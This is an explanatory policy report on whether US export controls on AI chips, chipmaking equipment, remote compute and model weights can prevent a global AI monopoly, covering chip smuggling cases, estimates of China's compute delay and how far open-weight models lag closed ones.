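# Can export controls or other government action prevent a global monopoly on highly capable AI?

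## What would a global monopoly on highly capable AI be, and what can governments control?

A global monopoly on highly capable AI would exist if one company, or the companies of one country, alone had AI of a given capability for long enough that others could neither match it nor check what its owners did with it. Nobody holds that position in December 2026. The strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete hard with one another. Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, are some months behind and let anyone download many of their models. Governments already treat the possibility of a monopoly as real, and their main tool so far has been the export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons.

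Companies, not governments, build most highly capable AI systems. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A state that wants to influence who holds the best models has to do so by permitting, forbidding or taxing what companies do.

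### Three meanings of monopoly

People in this debate use the word for three quite different situations, often without saying which they have in mind.

One kind is a company monopoly, in which a single developer pulls far ahead of all others, including its rivals in California. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that Sam Altman worries about a few powerful companies controlling AI, though he runs one of them, OpenAI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, also warns against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or products built on other companies' models, so they would profit from having many cheap models to choose from, whether or not the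 public benefited.

In a national monopoly, several companies may compete, but all of them answer to one government. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, treats Chinese leadership in AI as one of the gravest dangers of the coming years, because powerful models could automate surveillance and repression that now need human enforcers. It proposes an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In the future it hopes for, a few laboratories lead the world in 2028, all of them American, and China does not have comparable systems until 2029 or 2030. To Beijing, that looks close to the monopoly the paper warns against, held by the United States instead of China. China's premier, Li Qiang, said in July 2025 that monopoly and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", according to The Star's *China warns of AI ‘monopoly’ as US effort quickens* (2025).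 A year later, President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country", according to ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

Countries that produce no frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) have a version of this fear no matter which giant wins. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that either can cut other countries off. The French president has said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

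The remaining sense of "monopoly" concerns market share. A country whose models are second best but cheap could still supply most of the world's AI. This prospect alarms the chairmen of two US House committees, whose joint report the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November. They compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

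Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, compiled weekly downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They found downloads moving from American firms towards Chinese ones. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay on the national security law and policy website Just Security, puts the Chinese share at 41 percent of downloads over a recent twelve months. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because a student's experiment counts as much as a bank's production system. Anthropic maintains that companies still adopt Chinese models less than closed American ones.

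This kind of dominance is not a global monopoly in the sense used here, since anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its maker decides. But it can still lead to dependence, because users who keep the old version and cannot get the next one fall behind, slowly at first. The House chairmen point out that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

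### How a model is made and used

A large AI model starts as a program with a huge number of adjustable values. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through it, and computers adjust the values step by step so that the model's predictions gradually improve. The final values are called weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

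Both stages require compute, meaning processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. A developer short of compute can run fewer experiments, do only smaller training runs, and serve fewer customers. Similarly, a country could obtain a highly capable model and still lack the chips to use it throughout its army or economy.

The weights are the main target because they hold the results of training in a form that anyone can copy. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Distillation is a partial shortcut in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to give it some of the other's ability. This takes a great many answers but no access to the weights.

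With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, the developer keeps the weights. Users send requests to computers run by the developer or its partners and get back only the output. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines, and alter them. These models are often called "open source", a looser term. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that a developer can publish weights without the full training code or data, so a recipient can use and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

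Altering a model can include removing its safeguards. The House chairmen estimate that removing them from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. They also say the model could build complete tools for breaking into software at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Whether a five-month lead amounts to a monopoly depends on what its holder could do in that time.

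### Where a state can act

**Chips and the machines that make them** are the most concentrated part of the supply chain. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* reports that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, is the only source of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chips are physical objects, which helps the authorities enforce these restrictions, but not enough to stop smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

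**Rented computing.** A developer can train AI on chips it doesn't own by using the internet to rent time in a data centre on another continent. Anthropic's paper criticises American export law for covering the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have well over 60 percent of the world market for large-scale cloud computing, and the American government could order them to check their customers. Such checks would be harder to impose on foreign-owned data centres.

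**Closed weights and access to the running model.** A government can forbid a company to send its weights abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued such a rule for closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. A government can also restrict use of the model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Access matters even to a rival that cannot steal the weights, because the rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

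**Published weights.** A government can control open weights almost only before publication, by forbidding release or requiring safety tests first. Afterwards copies sit on machines all over the world, and the opposing sides agree on this. Microsoft and its fellow signers, who argue against restrictions, concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known sceptic of powerful open-weight models, says in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that nobody can revoke or update them. Even so, Anthropic does not advocate banning open-weight models. It asks for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. An American rule on publication would bind American developers,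 but the most popular open-weight models now come from China.

**Firms that host or use models.** Someone has to run a downloaded model, and a government can regulate companies in its territory. It could, for instance, bar certain models from public contracts or make firms disclose which models they run. The House investigation began with such firms, requesting documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. But a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn its origin. These measures also affect only what Americans use, without reducing anyone's capability abroad.

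### What an export control can achieve

The US Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. It lists controlled items and destinations, and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence (Zhipu is on it). It can also write to a single company to impose a licence requirement on that company's products alone. The department may grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Because "foreign person" includes foreign nationals inside the United States, a transfer to one of them can count as an export.

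The effect of an export control depends on the buyer's alternatives. If only one company in the world makes the product and nothing can replace it, as with ASML's most advanced machines, refusing to sell can keep the buyer from getting it for years. If the buyer can eventually make its own version, the control delays it. Where the buyer can turn to smugglers or rented data centres, the control mostly raises the price, which may ruin a small laboratory but barely affect one with state backing. People arguing over whether controls "work" lump these effects together. A control that doesn't shut a buyer out may still delay it, and a short delay can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what happens during it.

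Export controls can help prevent a Chinese monopoly by holding rivals back, but they do nothing to create a competitor for an American company that has pulled ahead of everyone. By weakening foreign competitors, they could make that company's position safer. Preventing a company monopoly requires other measures. The open-weight letter proposes some, including wider access to compute for start-ups and researchers and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools.

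### Two claims about the spread of AI

American strategists already disagreed about this before Chinese open-weight models became popular. For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed officials, companies and analysts in several countries and sorted their views into three strategies: keep the technology within a small group of allies, sell it as widely and quickly as possible, or trade access to it for concessions. The disagreement rests on two factual claims, and later evidence bears on both.

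The claim that diffusion (the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others) cannot be stopped rests on the number of routes it can take, such as published weights, adapted models and developer communities on every continent. The essay in Just Security takes a moderate form of this view. It accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment impose real costs and delays, and denies only that they can still determine who leads.

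Anthropic, by contrast, argues that a lead can be held. It says the other inputs to AI progress depend on compute, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments yield better methods, and the resulting models help to build their successors. It also argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, so closing those routes would let the gap widen. Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from weaker Chinese competition. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding its beliefs as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence.

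Both sides accept that controls cause some delay. Winter-Levy observed that they disagree largely because their forecasts for AI differ. People who expect sudden and enormous advances within a few years think almost any delay is worth having, because whoever is ahead at that moment may gain a decisive advantage. Those who expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, think a delay of months has serious drawbacks and little lasting effect, and they care more about which countries put the technology to use.

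## Have controls on AI chips held China back?

American controls have left Chinese laboratories with much less compute than their American rivals, though smuggling and rented data centres make up part of the shortfall. A rough calculation suggests the controls have set China back by somewhat less than a year, but it relies on old data and on assumptions that nobody can check properly.

### The rules since 2022

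*New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* describes the October 2022 controls, which covered chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence only for chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how fast they exchange data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, kept the calculating speed of its chips and slowed their connections. It sold these versions, the A800 and H800, to China legally for about a year.

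The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A typical AI chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same TPP for both. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

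The licence requirement begins at 4,800, or lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise get the same power by combining many small chips. The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so selling to one in Singapore required a licence, just as selling to its parent in Hangzhou did.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. It also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Without this memory, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims were to delay advanced AI in China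 and impair the country's efforts to build its own chip industry.

The Trump administration was less consistent. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a slow chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this promise into a regulation on 15 January. Until then the bureau had presumed it would refuse any application to sell such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit, at more than 30,000.

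The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. China's total may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product, so the ceiling stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips.

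In July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that few H200s had reached China so far, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. The American licenses apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

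By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong in November because they lacked Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

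These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for fewer than 100,000 H200s, so most of the Hong Kong stock must have come from sales in other quarters or from other sellers, or the reported number is too high. Either way, for much of 2026 China's government kept more H200s out of the country than the US government did.

### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

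Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He insisted that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never knowingly diverted anything. He said the chips were diverted further down the supply chain, in the hands of "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

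Much of the senators' questioning was about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore.

Chris McGuire reconstructs Megaspeed's rise in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Three weeks after the October 2023 rule extended the controls to Chinese companies everywhere, a newly founded Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts Megaspeed's purchases at $4.6 billion or more.

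Moving those chips into China, unlike renting them to Alibaba, would have broken the controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that Nvidia had looked into the company's shipments and found no proof of smuggling. Computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before being set up, and Nvidia's staff came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want them to see all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, reportedly in June 2025, but McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article says that the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The controls did not forbid selling chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States.

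On 8 December the Justice Department charged three technology executives with smuggling Nvidia chips (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). One of them heads a Chinese electronics company and worked with Megaspeed (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). The indictment adds to earlier allegations about servers from Supermicro.

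Criminal cases show how smugglers operate, but they're a poor guide to how much gets through, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for that. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference if sellers hid the destination from Malaysian officials and buyers declared the goods on arrival. Trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, so the result suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

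*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research organisation C4ADS, finds that restricted chips have reached Chinese universities and passed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. It draws on Chinese government records and on trade and company data.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a far higher estimate in *No Red Flags*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that means 750,000 to a million chips. The Malaysian discrepancy would pay for fewer than 100,000. Part of the difference arises because Juniewicz examined only one route over two years. But SemiAnalysis sells its research to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check its figure, and neither number should be treated as a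 measure of the whole trade.

### Renting what one cannot buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid most of this trouble by renting chips in Malaysia or Singapore from a non-Chinese owner. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the compute China rents abroad at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

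Renting also makes some of the evidence for smuggling harder to interpret. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces might show which chips a developer used, but the developer could have rented them in a data centre abroad.

The forecast for 2027 predates a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more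 than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that their operator runs as one system count together towards the limit. Chips already abroad come under the rule when their use changes, and data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. A company could train a small model on that many chips, but would need many years to train a frontier model. The rule also requires a licence for most chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American.

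This closes the largest legal gap in the controls, but enforcing it won't be simple. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows, and Megaspeed's suppliers either didn't know or didn't ask who was behind their customer. A Chinese developer might also spread its work over many unconnected data centres, each below the limit. Placing chips far apart hampers training runs but hardly affects inference and small experiments.

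Congress wants to tighten the controls and make it harder for a president to relax them. By 9 December the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export control acts, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports of all of ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which are a generation older than the extreme-ultraviolet machines China already cannot buy. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to have a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

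The third, the Chip Security Act, addresses smuggling directly. It would require exported chips to have some mechanism for verifying that nobody had diverted them, such as a signal that reveals their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic inspections would satisfy the version a House committee passed in March. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips first. Nvidia's experience with the boxes at Megaspeed is another reason to doubt inspections.

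### China's own chips

Chinese manufacturers can also fill part of the gap. Their main difficulty is that, without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, they have to print the finest circuits in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is a second bottleneck.

For a time, some Chinese chip designers avoided the first problem by ordering from TSMC in Taiwan through intermediaries. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found TSMC's silicon inside an AI chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips. The administration had not been fully enforcing the controls meant to prevent such orders, and the November 2026 rule restores them.

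Estimates of Huawei's production are scarce and uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler did not publish the method, and output has probably grown since. Still, the reported stock of H200s in Hong Kong is three times that number, and each H200 is faster than the Huawei chips of 2025. If Beijing is really leaving that many unused, it is giving up considerable compute now to guarantee its own manufacturers a market.

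Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of China's domestic demand, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining most, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But market share is a poor measure of how much compute a country has. China could reach 90 percent simply by keeping foreign chips out, even if its developers had fewer chips than they wanted. China's total compute, and how quickly its factories can increase it, matter more to the question of monopoly. The 2022 and 2024 controls on equipment and memory affect both, and may turn out to matter more than the limits on finished chips.

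### From fewer chips to lost months

A shortage of compute delays a laboratory but does not stop it, because developers find ways each year to get the same result from less computation. A laboratory that lacks the compute to train a model today can therefore train an equally good one later. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), placed models of different ages on a common scale of ability and estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

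After t years, then, the same result takes 1/6<sup>t</sup> as much compute. A rival with one k-th of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present result when 6<sup>t</sup> = k, a delay of t = log k / log 6 years. The delay is about 1.3 years with a tenth of the compute and about seven months with a third. The table also shows the delay if algorithms improved more slowly or more quickly than Ho and colleagues estimate.

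| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Delay if efficiency rises 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| One third | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| One fifth | 18 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the lead a given hardware advantage provides. This is a problem for people who favour chip controls because they expect very rapid progress, although they can reply that each month of lead matters more in such a period.

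The calculation assumes that the rival gets every new algorithm at once, but the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. A rival that learns of each one six months late falls six months further behind. One that has to find them alone needs compute for the experiments, so the shortage also slows its algorithmic progress. On the other hand, the formula holds the rival's compute fixed. If that compute doubles every year, a rival starting with a tenth needs only about 11 months. The formula also leaves out the chips needed for inference.

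Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

A large Chinese company can manage a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H200 running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so the 10,000 that several Chinese internet companies have reportedly obtained would finish the run in nine to ten months. Finishing in three months would require about 32,000 chips. With the 760 that now fit under the limit for rented data centres, the run would take more than ten years.

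So the controls probably don't prevent the best-equipped Chinese companies from carrying out one training run on the scale of a recent Claude model. They restrict how many such runs the companies can attempt and how many experiments they can do beforehand. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if a laboratory uses most of its compute to find out what to train and how. In that case, a shortage of compute holds back the laboratory's algorithms, which the simple formula assumes are unaffected.

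The ratio to put into the formula is itself uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public information on some 500 installations and found about 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. That five-to-one ratio implies a delay of about 11 months. But the data end in early 2025 and cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI compute, and Chinese owners of restricted chips have good reason not to disclose them. The study also counted machines by location, so China's share leaves out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad.

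That omission is large if Grunewald is right that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Counting them would bring the estimated delay well below 11 months. Testers do measure shorter lags than that between American and Chinese models, though distillation and published research may also help explain those shorter lags.

Grunewald's estimate implies that China would lose about half its compute if the American government closed both routes completely. By the formula, halving a rival's compute adds log 2 / log 6 of a year to the lead, or a little under five months, whatever the starting ratio. To produce the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic proposes through hardware alone, the United States would need six to 36 times its rival's compute. Stricter enforcement could therefore lengthen the American lead noticeably, but reaching the upper end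 of that range would also require secrecy about algorithms or the slower research that a compute shortage causes.

### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories better?

Critics of the controls argue that they have backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient, and usually cite DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model, the basis of the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to keep those connections from slowing down training, and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. They probably would have put less effort into communication between chips if the connections had been faster.

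But that doesn't mean the chip shortage left DeepSeek better off. An efficient method and ten times as many chips would have produced a stronger model than the efficient method alone. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese companies have since paid smugglers' prices for chips and rented data centres in other countries, which they would be unlikely to do if scarcity helped them. American laboratories, with far more chips, have also improved their algorithms very quickly, as Kaplan's account of Claude shows. The shortage may have determined which efficiencies DeepSeek looked for, but there is little sign that companies need a shortage to become more efficient.

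The argument is stronger for chips. Before 2022 Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei, because Nvidia's products were better and easy to get. The controls gave Huawei customers, whose money and complaints help it improve its next generation of chips. Beijing was subsidising the industry long before the controls, so they are not the only cause of its progress. But they strengthened Beijing's case for making chips at home, and its reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 suggests that it now considers dependence on Nvidia a greater danger than a year or two with less compute. If so, the controls may have gained the United States some months in AI but created a stronger competitor in chips later.

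The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. The controls also changed repeatedly, and companies stockpiled before each tightening. The leaks were large enough that a small measured effect might mean either that compute matters little or that China wasn't short of it. Since Beijing began restricting imports, part of the shortage has been China's own choice.

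Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be more informative than comparing China with the United States. The November rule may allow that comparison, because developers that have relied on data centres in Southeast Asia stand to lose much of their compute after 17 February 2027, while those using chips inside China do not. If the developers that relied on Southeast Asia fall behind the others during 2027, that would be better evidence that chip controls work than anything from the controls' first four years.

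## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

On well-known public tests, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three or four months. On tests whose questions developers cannot see, the lag was eight to ten months in the first half of 2026. Most estimates of the lag in hacking ability are between four and seven months.

These lags are roughly how long closed developers have exclusive control of a capability today, although several American companies share that control. They also give an idea of how far behind China is, because its strongest models are mostly open-weight. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 came out on the same day, and Qwen scored slightly lower when the research organisation Epoch AI compared models in May 2026.

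### Measuring a lag

Testers give open and closed models the same test, then find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests when it came out on 20 January 2025, so R1 was 4.3 months behind.

That was the lag on the day of R1's release. If no better open model had come out in the next month, the lag would have grown to more than five months. We also can't tell from such a figure when open models will match today's closed models, because that hasn't happened yet.

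Epoch AI deals with the first problem by averaging over many days. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

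The word "significantly" makes a big difference to the average lag. Epoch recalculated the scores many times, each time from a different random sample of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, which is a lenient standard. If Epoch had simply required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

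Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released in August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November. Under the strict rule, it was at least five months behind when it came out in April. But the uncertainty range for its score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the 158 scored by GPT-5.5, one of the strongest closed models of that spring. The lenient rule is defensible when the range is that wide, though it tends to make open models look closer than they are.

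In an earlier measurement, from October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months. That average covered almost three years, from January 2023, whereas the later one covered five months. The difference in score was about 7 points in the earlier measurement and 8 in the later one, which had an uncertainty range of 7 to 11. So the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

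*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, matches each record-setting open model with the first closed model that had the same score on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind the closed model it matched.

The most recent figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which on 3 December put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag would be almost twice as long.

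### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

The choice of tests affects the result more than the counting method does. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested some of the same models that Artificial Analysis ranks. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

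| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 months, level with GPT-5.4 |
| British short hacking tasks | 5 months, level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 months, level with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| British simulated network attack | More than 7 months, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Just under 7 months, level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
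| American general assessment | About 8 months | About 6 months, level with GPT-5.2 |

The two middle rows concern a single skill, so they could easily differ from the others. But the first and last rows are both supposed to measure general ability, and their figures for DeepSeek's model are almost six months apart.

A likely reason is that developers can prepare for public benchmarks but not for private ones. The questions on a public benchmark are online, often with the answers, and may end up in a model's training data by accident. A developer can also train a model on similar problems and keep whichever version scores best. Testers keep the questions on a private benchmark secret.

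The WeirdML team, which runs a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it chose a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model reaching each score. This gave about 110 lags. In the first half of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

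The true difference could be smaller. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and hosting faults can lower a model's score. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some "private" tests. For example, OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Still, Epoch AI also thinks open models do worse on private tests, and gives this as a reason its own four-month figure may be too low.

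Open models also seem to lag further behind on new kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a September 2026 test in which models had to reason about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind. Developers have presumably spent less effort on furniture assembly than on the standard coding and mathematics tests.

Even private benchmarks consist of tidy problems with checkable answers, unlike most work. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag is even longer on real work, because the large closed developers have more business customers and learn from the problems those customers run into. This is a guess, but it fits some users' experience. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, yet its staff kept using Fable for their daily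 work. They attribute this partly to the better tools Anthropic has built around its model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

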